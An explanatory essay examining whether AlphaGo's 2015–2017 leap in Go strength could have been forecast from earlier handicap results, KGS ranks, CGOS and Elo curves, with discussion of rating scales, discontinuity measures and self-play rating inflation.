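# Were sudden jumps in narrow AI abilities visible beforehand in rating and benchmark curves?

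## What counts as a jump, and how strength is measured

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than the opponent. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess, and for decades the search methods that worked in chess did badly at Go. Between 5 and 9 October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five formal games against Fan Hui, a professional of the second rank and the reigning European champion. AlphaGo won all five, though Fan Hui won two of the five faster informal games they played that week. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reported the match the following January in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. Before this match, no program had beaten a professional at the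 full game without a handicap, and they wrote that people had believed this to be at least a decade away.

People disagree about whether AlphaGo's strength was predictable from the record of earlier Go programs. Some argue that programs had been improving for years, and that extending the trend would have predicted professional-level play at about the right date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, holds the opposite view. In a passage that Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* reprints, he says that AlphaGo contained very little that was new, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". The dispute is partly about facts, but much of it depends on which scale to plot, which part of the curve to treat as the trend, and how large a departure must be to count as a break.

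### How the programs choose a move

Chess programs look some moves ahead and score the positions they reach with an evaluation function, but nobody had a good one for Go. Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers took up in 2006, instead plays the game to the end from a given position with partly random moves and records who won. One such playout is almost useless, but the average over thousands is a usable estimate of who is ahead. The tree is the program's record of the moves it has tried and their results. Each new simulation follows moves down the tree, preferring those with good results so far and giving a bonus to those it has seldom tried. At the edge of the tree it adds a position, plays the game out from there, and updates the record of every move on the path with the result. Good moves get more and more of the simulations, and the program typically plays the one it has visited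 most. More computing power allows more simulations, so after 2006 programs played better on faster machines. Between about 2000 and 2006 faster machines had hardly helped, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a page that charts public games between people and programs.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network. A policy network takes in the board and outputs a probability for every legal move. Silver and colleagues trained theirs on about 30 million positions from games between strong players until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best network from other groups. A value network takes in the same board and outputs a single number that estimates who will win. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game that an improved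 policy network had played against itself. At each step down the tree, the program picks the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of that move so far, and u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. The policy network therefore narrows the search to fewer moves, and the value network evaluates a position without playing it out. AlphaGo also ran fast playouts, and gave their results and the value network's estimate equal weight.

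### Ranks and handicap stones

Go players state their strength as a rank. On KGS, an internet server where people and programs have earned ranks by playing people, beginners start at 30 kyu and move down in number to 1 kyu as they improve. The next rank is 1 dan, and amateur dan ranks rise from there to 9 dan. The Nihon Ki-in, the Japanese Go association, uses a scale from 25 kyu to 8 dan. Ranks from different countries and servers do not correspond closely.

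The difference in rank also sets the handicap. The weaker player puts extra stones on the board before the game, about one for each rank, and the two should then win equally often. KGS's *Rating System* gives the example of a 2 dan playing a 3 kyu, who is four ranks weaker and gets four stones. Handicaps let people measure a program's strength long before it could win an even game. At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals each gave Handtalk, then the leading program, 11 stones. One trainee won and two lost. Computer-go.info treats the trainees as amateur 6 dan and estimates Handtalk's strength at about 6 kyu. A handicap of n stones counts as n − ½ ranks in such calculations. Black would have had the first move anyway, so n stones give only n − 1 free moves, and dropping komi, the points White normally gets for moving second, adds another half.

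Go associations award professional dan grades, which form a separate scale and are not computed from results by a server. These grades are much closer together than amateur ones. Computer-go.info treats one professional grade as a third of a stone. The European Go Database, which computed the European federation's official ratings from November 1998, set amateur grades 100 points apart and professional grades 30 points apart, with professional 1 dan equal to amateur 7 dan. By either measure, the weakest and strongest professional grades are about two and a half stones apart. The range is this narrow because associations certify only players who are already near the top of human play and, as *Professional Go handicaps* notes, do not generally give the first grade to someone who will stay at it.

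### Elo ratings

Elo ratings ignore titles and work from game results. If A and B are the ratings of two players, the first player's expected score in one game, with a win counting 1 and a loss 0, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

If two players are rated 1,700 and 1,500, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76, so the stronger player should win about 76% of the time. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that a 400-point gap makes the odds ten to one, or about 91%. Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 2,000 can't be interpreted until someone ties the list to a known player, and two lists with different anchors can't be compared directly. The Computer Go Server (CGOS), where programs play only one another, has its own list.

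Large rating gaps are less reliable than small ones. Suppose one player beats a second 80% of the time, and the second beats a third 80% of the time. The formula above gives the first player a 94.1% chance against the third. A normal curve, apparently Arpad Elo's original choice, gives 95.4%, according to Labelle's *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (2016). The difference is small for one link, but a fifteen-year curve chains many links together, since the programs at its two ends may never have played each other. A player who never loses has no finite rating. AlphaGo on a single machine came close to this, winning 494 of 495 even games against other programs, and DeepMind's team also tested it in games where it gave its opponents four handicap stones.

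### Why the same programs give different curves

The choice between ranks and Elo points matters because a rank is worth more Elo points among strong players than among weak ones. Strong players are more consistent, so a player who is one rank better than the opponent wins more often at the top than at the bottom. The winning chances below come from the European Go Database, and the last column converts them to Elo points with the Elo formula.

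| Player's rank | Chance of beating someone one grade stronger | One grade in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 37.8% | 87 |
| 10 kyu | 33.9% | 116 |
| 1 dan | 26.9% | 174 |
| 4 dan | 23.6% | 204 |
| 7 dan | 19.3% | 248 |

A program that gained exactly one rank a year would appear as a straight line on a chart of ranks. On an Elo chart, the line would bend upwards, because the program would gain 87 points in its first year and more than 200 a year once it was a strong amateur. Someone who saw only the Elo chart would report that progress was accelerating.

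Estimates of how many Elo points a handicap stone is worth also vary. Labelle collected figures ranging from about 50 points per stone on one server to about 300 among professionals. The American Go Association assumed about 270 at every level, which Labelle thinks is clearly too much for weak players. Silver and colleagues treated 230 points, a 79% chance of winning, as roughly one amateur dan, but the value of a stone varied between programs in their own tournament. Four handicap stones raised Crazy Stone, the strongest of three rival programs, by 597 points, Zen by 525, and Pachi, the weakest, by 458. White kept komi in those games, so four stones were worth three free moves, and dividing by three gives 199, 175 and 153 points per stone. Three programs is a small sample, but a stone was worth more to the stronger ones, as you would expect from the European figures.

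Computer-go.info's graph assumes that a handicap stone represents the same difference in strength at every level, and the site acknowledges other weaknesses in its data. Programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui, so a curve through both results combines the effects of better programs and more powerful hardware.

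### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, went looking for sudden advances in 38 technological trends, from bridge spans to chess programs. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as progress far above what extrapolation would have led one to expect, and measures it by how many years early the progress came:

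size in years = (new level − last level) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last level

In an invented example, the best program on a rating list climbs from 1,200 to 1,800 Elo in ten years, or 60 points a year. Two years later, a new program enters at 2,400. The extra 600 points would have taken ten years at the old rate but took two, so the discontinuity is eight years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred "large", so this one would not be on its list. Those cut-offs suit trends that run for centuries. In the fifteen years from 2000 to 2015, a jump of five or eight years would be a big event, so the size in years is more useful than the label.

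Nearly all the judgement lies in choosing the "earlier yearly rate". AI Impacts (2019) uses the average rate between the first and last points of the period a researcher judges to be the current trend, and reconsiders that period with each new point. Suppose that in the invented case most of the gain came in the last four years, at 120 points a year. Someone who takes those four years as the trend gets 600/120 − 2, a discontinuity of three years instead of eight. For this reason, AI Impacts separately marks a discontinuity as "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside it, which rules out even large jumps in noisy or sparse records.

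The measured size of a jump also depends on the scale. Suppose a program climbs one rank a year for twenty years, from 20 kyu to 1 dan, and then jumps to 5 dan in a single year. Measured in ranks, that is four years of progress in one, or a three-year discontinuity. If we convert each step to Elo at the European rates and average over the same twenty years, the same jump is a discontinuity of more than five years.

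AI Impacts has not completed a case study of Go. In its list of promising research projects, which Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes, the group named Go as a particularly important case to check, with the Elo ratings adjusted for hardware.

### Jumps, bends and thresholds

People often say "jump" when they mean a change of slope. Suppose a program that had gained 60 points a year starts to gain 180. Each year puts it only two years further ahead of the old trend, so no single release looks remarkable, but after five years it is ten years ahead. AI Impacts gives the example of land speed records, which were growing by 1.8 miles per hour a year around the arrival of the first jet-propelled car and by 164 miles per hour a year afterwards. A forecaster can catch a change of slope by refitting the curve a year or two in, but a true jump is already over by the time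 it shows up in the data.

Crossing a human threshold is different again, because it needs no break in the curve. A program that improves smoothly will still beat its first professional on a particular day, and newspapers will report it. Chess is the usual example. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no discontinuity larger than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018, the period in which machines overtook the world champion. The effect is stronger in Go because the professional ranks span a narrow range of strength. A program that gained one stone a year would spend well over thirty years at amateur level, then pass from the weakest professional to the strongest in about two and a half years, which would seem sudden to the professionals.

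The first win also can't be used to measure progress. The number of professionals a program had beaten on even terms went from zero to one in October 2015, and under the formula any first step up from zero equals infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes such first steps for that reason.

### A test that hindsight cannot help

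To test fairly whether an event was foreshadowed, an analyst picks a cutoff date, writes down a forecast with a margin of error using only information public by then, and then compares it with what happened. The event was foreshadowed if it fell inside the margin. A curve fitted to data that already includes AlphaGo's result is therefore not evidence that the curve predicted it. The same test applies to trend extrapolation, which extends a fitted curve, and expert elicitation, which asks knowledgeable people for dates or probabilities.

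A forecast can use only results published before it was made. The Fan Hui match took place in October 2015, but the paper came out on 28 January 2016, so an outsider forecasting in December 2015 could not have used it. Computer-go.info last updated its page on 8 February 2016, with AlphaGo already on the chart, so only the earlier points can be used. The forecast's margin must also be narrow enough that the forecast could prove wrong. "Some time in the next thirty years" would have been correct for Go but too broad to be useful.

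In the invented case, a forecaster at year ten, when the best rating was 1,800, could have used either rate. The list would reach 2,400 in year twenty at 60 points a year, or in year fifteen at 120. An honest forecast would have given the full range from year fifteen to year twenty. The program came in year twelve, so the curve did not foreshadow it, even though the jump falls short of the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial.

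## The record of computer Go from 2000 to autumn 2015

Four sets of figures on the strength of Go programs were available in autumn 2015. Two were the KGS ranks and the CGOS ratings. The third was a list of public games between programs and people going back to 1986, kept by Nick Wedd, who runs computer-go.info. It gave the date, opponent, handicap, result and often the hardware. For the fourth, Grace (2013) compiled prize matches, KGS ranks and older guesses in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a study of how fast algorithms improve, and concluded that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades.

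Grace took prize results from Wedd's list and most of the later figures from KGS, so agreement between her report and those two records isn't independent confirmation. Her other figures came from Sensei's Library, a Go wiki, and from David Fotland, who wrote the Go program The Many Faces of Go. Fotland warned that the data from before programs played on KGS were poor, because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Her report dates from December 2013, so it doesn't cover the two years before AlphaGo.

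The CGOS record has a worse gap, because the server was down from 2012 to 2015. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the highest rating on the server over time and describes slow progress from 2006 to 2012, then a big jump on the full board in 2016. When the server came back, programs had 15 minutes for a full-board game instead of 20. GNU Go, an old free program whose rating the server fixes at 1,800, links the ratings from before and after the gap, but strong programs were far better than it by then. The gap is unfortunate, because CGOS was the one series that didn't depend on how well or how seriously a human played.

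### The results in order

The table combines the main results from computer-go.info with the KGS ranks. For handicap games, the last column gives the rank at which a program would have had an even chance of winning, using the conversions behind computer-go.info's graph. For example, Takemiya Masaki is a 9 dan professional, which counts as amateur 9 dan, and a four-stone handicap takes off 3½ ranks, so a program would have needed to be between 5 and 6 dan to have an even chance against him. A win suggests that the program was at least about that strong, and a loss suggests that it was weaker.

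| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Program's result | Even-chance or KGS rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1997 | HandTalk | three trainee professionals | 11 stones | won 2 of 3 | 6 kyu |
| Nov 1998 to Nov 2000 | Many Faces of Go, Go4++, Wulu | three trainees each year | 9 stones | lost all 9 | 3–4 kyu |
| Aug 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, professional 8 dan | 9 stones | won | 1 kyu |
| Dec 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, professional 4 dan | 7 stones | won | 1 dan |
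| July 2010 | Zen | Chou Ping-Chiang, professional 4 dan | 6 stones | won | 2 dan |
| Aug 2010 | Zen | players on KGS | varied | held its rank | 3 dan |
| June 2011 | Zen | players on KGS | varied | held its rank | 5 dan |
| Aug 2011 | Zen | Hayashi Kozo, professional 6 dan | 5 stones | won | 3–4 dan |
| Mar 2012 | Zen | players on KGS | varied | held its rank | 6 dan |
| Mar 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, professional 9 dan | 4 stones | won | 5–6 dan |
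| Mar 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio, professional 9 dan | 4 stones | won | 5–6 dan |
| Mar 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto, professional 9 dan | 4 stones | won | 5–6 dan |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Franz-Josef Dickhut, amateur 6 dan | even | lost 3–1 | 6 dan |
| Mar 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun, professional 9 dan | 4 stones | won | 5–6 dan |
| Mar 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun | 3 stones | lost | 6–7 dan |
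| Oct 2015 | Zen | Franz-Josef Dickhut | even | lost 3–1 | 6 dan |

Judged by the handicap wins alone, programs gained about five ranks between the end of 1997 and August 2008, or a little under half a rank a year. They gained about five more by March 2012, or about one and a half ranks a year, and then none in the next three years. Grace's figure of one stone a year is therefore an average over periods with very different rates of progress.

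Most of these estimates rest on a single game. They are probably also too early, since a program that tries a handicap several times will usually win once before it can win half the time. MoGo had lost a nine-stone game to the professional Catalin Taranu five months before it beat Kim.

### The Ing Prize and the weak years

Until 2000 the Ing Foundation of Taiwan ran a yearly computer Go tournament and let the winner play three trainee professionals for extra money. Each handicap from 17 stones down to an even match had its own prize, and the prize for the even match was 40 million Taiwanese dollars, or over a million US dollars. Programs won the 17-stone prize in 1991, the 15-stone and 13-stone prizes in 1995 and the 11-stone prize in 1997. No program won the nine-stone prize, though three tried between 1998 and 2000 and lost every game.

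The prizes at that end of the list were two stones apart, so a program could improve by one rank without winning a further prize. This may explain some of the unevenness Grace noticed in the Ing results, where programs gained four stones in one year and none in three other years.

Between the end of 2000 and March 2008, the list has only three full-board games. The programs won all three, but on very generous terms. In 2005 Many Faces of Go beat a 13-year-old of about 6 dan who gave it 15 stones. That implies a strength of 9 or 10 kyu, and HandTalk had already done better in 1997. The boy was also nervous, because he was playing on stage in front of an audience while a professional commented on the game, and he gave up points in the endgame to avoid blunders.

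So the handicap games can't show whether programs improved in those years. The evidence that they were weak comes from reports by people in the field. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* describes programs in 2006 as still improving, but more slowly than before. Faster processors did little for them, because the best methods of the time scaled badly or not at all.

### The climb after tree search

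MoGo, a French program that used Monte Carlo tree search, beat Kim Myungwan with a nine-stone handicap in August 2008. Kim estimated its strength at 2 or 3 dan, according to the British Go Association, while the conversion in the table gives 1 kyu. In September Kim gave MoGo only seven stones and won twice. In the first of those games, MoGo spent moves 39 to 73 chasing a group of stones it could not capture.

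Handicaps still kept falling. Crazy Stone beat the professional Aoba Kaori at eight stones in September 2008 and at seven in December. Zen, a Japanese program, lost to her at six stones in November 2009 and beat her at six a year later. Zen then won at five stones in 2011. In March 2012 it beat Takemiya twice on the same day, by eleven points with five stones and by twenty points with four. Takemiya said, "I had no idea that computer go had come this far." The programs also faced higher-ranked professionals over this period, from 4 dan in 2008 to 9 dan in 2012, so the table shows a steeper rise than the handicaps alone.

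Yoyoma, a member of the Go forum Life in 19x19, followed the same climb on KGS. In August 2010 yoyoma reported that Zen was the first program to hold 3 dan for at least 20 games (*Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!*, 2010). It had also been the first to hold 1 dan and 2 dan. By June 2011 the version Zen19D was holding 5 dan (yoyoma, *Computers reach 5d on KGS*). The following March it reached 6 dan and won 62% of 58 rated games there (yoyoma, *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, 2012).

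That is three ranks in 19 months, much faster than the "close to one dan per year" that Grace found for Zen on KGS. But Grace followed the Zen19 account throughout, while the 5 dan and 6 dan ranks belonged to Zen19D, which ran on a cluster of computers and played very fast games.

Programs also improved at slower games. John Tromp, an amateur 2 dan, bet $1,000 that he could beat a program in a match, and in December 2010 he beat Many Faces of Go 4–0. In January 2012 he played a second match, against Zen, with 90 minutes each, and lost 3–1. Because he faced different programs, the two matches don't measure how much any one program improved.

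### Three distortions

Part of any rise in the curve comes from hardware, although each doubling of hardware added less strength than the last. MoGo had about 3,200 processor cores when it beat Kim. Four months later, Crazy Stone won its seven-stone game on a PC with eight. The two results are close together on a chart, but MoGo had 400 times as many cores. Zen19D ran on six PCs with 26 cores in total in 2011, while the version that beat Takemiya used 22. Hardware also affects Grace's KGS figures, because people could run their programs on any machine and tended to use better ones for important tournaments.

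Zen19D played its KGS games at 15 seconds a move. People play much worse at that speed because they need extra time for the few positions that are hard to read. In August 2010, when Zen held 3 dan in fast games, the same program on another account with half an hour of main time was on the border between 1 kyu and 1 dan. Some forum members thought the lower rank reflected its real strength. By 2011 yoyoma put the loss in slower games at about one stone, and Zen19D's profile listed estimates of 5 dan for fast games and 4 dan for longer ones. A Zen account that played slower games reached 5 dan in January 2012, seven months after the fast one. Anyone using KGS ranks to predict a serious match should therefore have subtracted at least one rank.

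People who play one program repeatedly learn its weaknesses, which can be worth nine stones or more, according to computer-go.info. Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu amateur who had studied HandTalk over many games, beat it in 1998 while giving it 17 stones according to the site's table, or 20 according to its introduction. Even the smaller figure puts HandTalk at about 21 or 22 kyu, some 15 ranks below what it had shown against the trainees eight months earlier. Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but probably not 15 ranks weaker. Two weeks after the table's date for that game, Martin Müller, an amateur 5 dan, gave Many Faces of Go 29 stones and won. The site's graph excludes games at 18 stones or more, so it leaves out the worst of these results.

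Tree search made programs harder to exploit, because random playouts mean that a program may not repeat its mistakes, but players still learned to do better against them. At an event in Taiwan in February 2009, several players played short series against MoGo, and whenever both sides won at least one game, the human had lost the first and won the rest. In the forum thread *Pros making progress against AI* (2017), John Fairbairn reported that young Japanese professionals had won 18 of 102 games against a newer version of Zen, mostly late in their first month of practice.

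These distortions don't neatly cancel out. Fast games and powerful hardware make programs look stronger than they would in an ordinary match, while practised opponents make them look weaker. All of these distortions act at once on a program that moves from an anonymous KGS account to a public match against someone who has studied it.

### The stall

From March 2012 to the summer of 2015, no program on computer-go.info's list beat a professional with a handicap of fewer than four stones. The British Go Association's history seems to contradict this with a June 2013 win by Zen over "another top professional" at three stones. However, computer-go.info lists that opponent only as 9 dan on the internet server Tygem, while other entries mark professionals with a professional grade. If he was an amateur, the first win by a program over a professional at three stones came in March 2016, when Zen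 beat Kobayashi Koichi.

The games at four stones look even worse for the programs. In 2012 Zen won five of its six listed games against professionals at that handicap. From 2013 until AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui it won one of seven, excluding a 2013 event for which the list doesn't show which program played which game. The opponents in the two periods were about equally strong. Thirteen games are weak evidence, and it would be odd if Zen had got worse. Professionals may have learned what to expect, or they may have begun to try harder. The British Go Association says it isn't clear how seriously they took these exhibitions. In either case, the 2012 wins probably overstated Zen's strength, and that overestimate explains some of the stall.

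On 17 March 2015, Cho Chikun, one of the great Japanese champions, played two programs in a yearly exhibition that the Nihon Ki-in ran with the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo. He lost to DolBaram, a newer program, which received four handicap stones, and beat Crazy Stone, which received three. The programs came from the university's computer Go tournament, which Takeshi Ito and Masakazu Muramatsu organised. In their article on AlphaGo, *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁* ("Computer Go using deep learning"), Ito and Muramatsu (2016) wrote that Cho had shown a clear difference in strength at three stones. They added that people took the gap between programs and professionals to be at least that large, and thought a win without a handicap was about ten years off.

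KGS ranks stalled as well. When Zen19D reached 6 dan in March 2012, 22 of the 27 voters in the forum's poll expected a program to hold 7 dan within two years, but it took nearly four. The slowdown is only slightly smaller when the ranks are converted to Elo points. At the European conversion rates, Zen gained roughly 380 points a year as it climbed from 3 to 6 dan, and roughly 60 a year on the way to the next rank.

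The even matches with Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan and eleven times German champion, fit this picture. He played Crazy Stone in 2014 and Zen in October 2015, and both times he lost the first game by 1½ points and won the next three. This is the same pattern as in Taiwan, and it suggests that he adapted during each match. Each player had an hour of main time, so these games are a better guide to serious play than most of the KGS record. Winning one game in four puts a program about 190 Elo points below Dickhut, or roughly one grade at his level, though four games leave a wide margin of error. The two matches show no progress in a year, although he faced a different program each time.

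Dickhut's second match took place in the same month as AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui. Dickhut's European rating was then 2,547 and Fan's was 2,759, a difference of about two amateur grades. Dickhut's match was public and, as the International Go Federation's *Deep Learning Takes Computer Go to the Professional Level* notes, apparently reaffirmed that humans were better. The result of AlphaGo's match came out three months later.

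### The late signs, and when they became public

Before the Fan Hui match began on 5 October 2015, the new signs of progress were in the methods and not yet in the ratings. Two papers published in December 2014, Clark and Storkey's *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* and Maddison, Huang and colleagues' *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described neural networks that regularly beat GNU Go without any search. Aja Huang and David Silver, two of the second paper's four authors, worked at DeepMind, so anyone who followed the field could have known that the company was working on Go. Programmers started to try such networks in their own programs at about the same time. On 3 and 4 October 2015, a newcomer called nlp, which played its network's first choice at every move, came third on the small 9 by 9 board at a tournament in Japan, according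 to computer-go.info's *2015 CGF Open* (2015).

Facebook's program darkforest had also been playing on KGS since 31 August 2015. It chose its moves with a neural network and, like nlp, did no search. It didn't have a rank, so nobody could have inferred its later strength from the KGS ranks in September. When AlphaGo first played Fan Hui, the best public results for any program were still those from 2012.

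More evidence appeared between the match and its announcement on 28 January 2016, some of it misleading. On 14 November 2015, DolBaram lost to the professional 7 dan Lian Xiao with four handicap stones and again with five, and won only with six, although it had beaten Cho with four eight months earlier.

Darkforest got a KGS rank in late November. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) reports that the first version settled at around 1 kyu to 1 dan, the second was a strong 2 dan, and the third reached a stable 3 dan, all without search. Tian and Zhu then added tree search to make darkfmcts3, which held 5 dan running on 44 graphics chips and taking 13 seconds a move. It also won one of two games against a Korean professional 6 dan who gave it four stones. This was fast progress for a program only a few months old, but its rank was no higher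 than Zen's had been in 2011.

Outsiders could watch darkfmcts3, Facebook's program, in a KGS tournament for programs on 10 January 2016. It finished third, behind Zen and DolBaram (*Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament*, 2016). It ran out of time against Zen in a winning position, and Tian and Zhu say that it would otherwise have taken first place. By the published table, it would only have drawn level with DolBaram, which had beaten it. The entrants' hardware ranged from a single processor thread for GNU Go to 128 cores and eight graphics chips for abakus, which came fourth. At least three of the eight entrants used neural networks. The 5 dan rank is harder to date. Tian and Zhu report it in a revised version of their paper that already cites AlphaGo, so that version came after the AlphaGo announcement, though people on KGS could have seen the rank earlier.

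Zen reached 7 dan too late to warn of AlphaGo's win, though people sometimes cite it as a warning. On 28 January, the day after the forum's first post about the win, yoyoma wrote that a new version called Zen19X had just become the first program to hold that rank. He added that two days earlier it would have been "the biggest news in computer go in 4 ...". Zen had entered KGS's list of the top 100 players a few days before, so anyone checking that week could have seen a hint of the improvement.

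Other forum members doubted the rank at first, because Zen19X had earned it mostly by giving moderate handicaps to low-dan players and had played only one even game against a 7 dan. The doubts faded by 31 January, when it had beaten two players each at 6, 7 and 8 dan. One of them was the European professional Pavol Lisý, but he and Zen19X played without komi, which gives Black a small advantage.

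## How strong AlphaGo and its successors were, 2015 to 2017

In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published Elo ratings for four versions of AlphaGo on a single list in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Fan beat Fan Hui in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Master played leading professionals online in January 2017 and won every game. AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself and used one network in place of separate policy and value networks.

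| Version | Date | Hardware | Elo | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Oct 2015 | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | 3,144 | beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Mar 2016 | 48 TPUs on many machines | 3,739 | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Jan 2017 | 4 TPUs on one machine | 4,858 | beat professionals 60–0 online, and Ke Jie 3–0 in May |
| AlphaGo Zero | published Oct 2017 | 4 TPUs on one machine | 5,185 | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

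CPUs are ordinary processors, GPUs are graphics chips, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. The ratings come mainly from games at five seconds a move, while the matches against Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie were much slower.

The version of AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 used a large network that DeepMind trained for 40 days. After three days of training, a smaller network had already beaten AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. Even without search, when it played the move it ranked highest every turn, the large network rated 3,055, only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan.

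AlphaGo used 176 GPUs against Fan Hui. DeepMind's 2016 paper gives that number for the version that ran on many machines, in a passage that yoyoma quoted in the forum thread *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-0*, and Silver and colleagues confirmed in 2017 that Fan Hui played this version. Computer-go.info gives 48, which is probably the number of CPUs in the single-machine version, which had 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. *Human vs. Computer Go* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2016) gives 280 for the version that ran on many machines, but that number seems to come from a larger set-up that DeepMind also tested. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gave the 176 GPUs for the Lee Sedol match too, but AlphaGo Lee ran on TPUs.

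The ratings of the older programs come from a tournament in the 2016 paper:

| Program and version | Settings | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone 2015 | 32 CPUs, 5 seconds a move | 1,929 |
| Zen 5 | 8 CPUs, 5 seconds a move | 1,888 |
| Pachi 10.99 | 16 CPUs, 400,000 simulations a move | 1,298 |
| Fuego svn1989 | 16 CPUs, 100,000 simulations a move | 1,148 |
| GNU Go 3.8 | 1 CPU, level 10 | 431 |

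On the same list, AlphaGo had a rating of 2,890 on a single machine and 3,140 on many machines. These ratings use a different scale from CGOS, where GNU Go has 1,800 points.

### Tying the scale to human players

In 2016 DeepMind anchored its rating list to human ratings by setting Fan Hui at 2,908 points, his professional rating at the time. For the 2017 list, Silver and colleagues kept the 2016 ratings of AlphaGo Fan, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GNU Go. They also included AlphaGo's results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because otherwise its ratings would have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

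Ten games against two people are little evidence for a scale nearly 5,000 points long, but the results fit the human ratings. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, keeps an online rating list of professionals. After the match it had Lee Sedol at 3,525, according to Lee and colleagues. AlphaGo Lee won four of the five games, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 points and would put it at about 3,765, close to DeepMind's 3,739. Coulom's list put AlphaGo lower, at 3,590, second in the world behind Ke Jie at 3,624. Five games are too few to show which figure is right, or even to rule out that Lee Sedol was slightly stronger.

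Fan Hui's rating is also uncertain. Coulom's list had him at 2,990 in September 2016, and yoyoma, in *Zen19K 8d* (2016), thought the list probably overrated Western professionals because they and Asian professionals are largely separate groups of players. An error in Fan's rating would move every program on the 2016 list up or down by the same amount, so it wouldn't change the gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo.

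The ratings of Master and Zero have much weaker support. The only human games Silver and colleagues mention using are those against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, so any rating above AlphaGo Lee's depends on games between versions of AlphaGo.

### Why games between versions can exaggerate progress

A program that learns from its own games gets good at playing the positions that similar programs reach and at exploiting their mistakes, some of which unrelated opponents may not make. Suppose each of ten new versions beats the one before it in 64% of games. Each win rate is worth 100 Elo points, so the ratings show a total gain of 1,000. If half of each gain comes from exploiting a weakness that only the previous version had, the last version would be only 500 points stronger than the original against unrelated opponents. Versions can also share a weakness that none of them exploits, which doesn't affect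 their ratings until another opponent finds it.

The way developers choose new versions can add to the problem. *SAI* (2019), a paper about a program that learns Go from self-play, says that ratings are believed to inflate when a new network plays only its predecessor, particularly if it has to pass a test to replace it. In AlphaGo Zero's training, a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against its predecessor to replace it. About one in fifty networks that were no better than the old one would pass by luck, and each would appear to have gained at least 35 rating points. This matters more for the curve of Zero's strength during training than for its final rating, which came from a separate tournament.

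Elo also assumes that if A is stronger than B, and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) found a case in DeepMind's 2016 results where this fails. One stripped-down version of AlphaGo used only the value network, and another used only the policy network. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Fitted Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

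A program's estimated strength can depend heavily on the choice of opponents. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in December 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by the same method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) based its Go rating on games between successive versions of AlphaZero and games against one other player, AlphaGo Lee. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) later estimated AlphaZero's strength relative to human players, using GNU Go, Pachi and Lee Sedol in turn as the link to human ratings. For AlphaZero with a search of 800 simulations a move, the estimates ranged from the top 300 human players to slightly better than any human.

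Master's games against people give a lower limit on its strength. It won 60 in a row, so it would very probably win at least 95% of such games, which would make it at least 500 rating points stronger than its average opponent. Those games were fast, which favours programs, but Master also won all three of its slow games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, uses the Ke Jie match to date superhuman play to 2017. She notes that three wins don't prove Master was the better player. But Zero beat Master 89–11, so if Master could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, Zero should win more than half. This argument relies on Elo's assumption, but the assumption only has to hold roughly, because Master had done so well against people.

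The size of Zero's lead over humans is much less certain. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts Zero's rating more than 1,500 points above the best human ratings. With a 1,500-point gap, the best human would win about one game in 5,600, but nobody has tested this.

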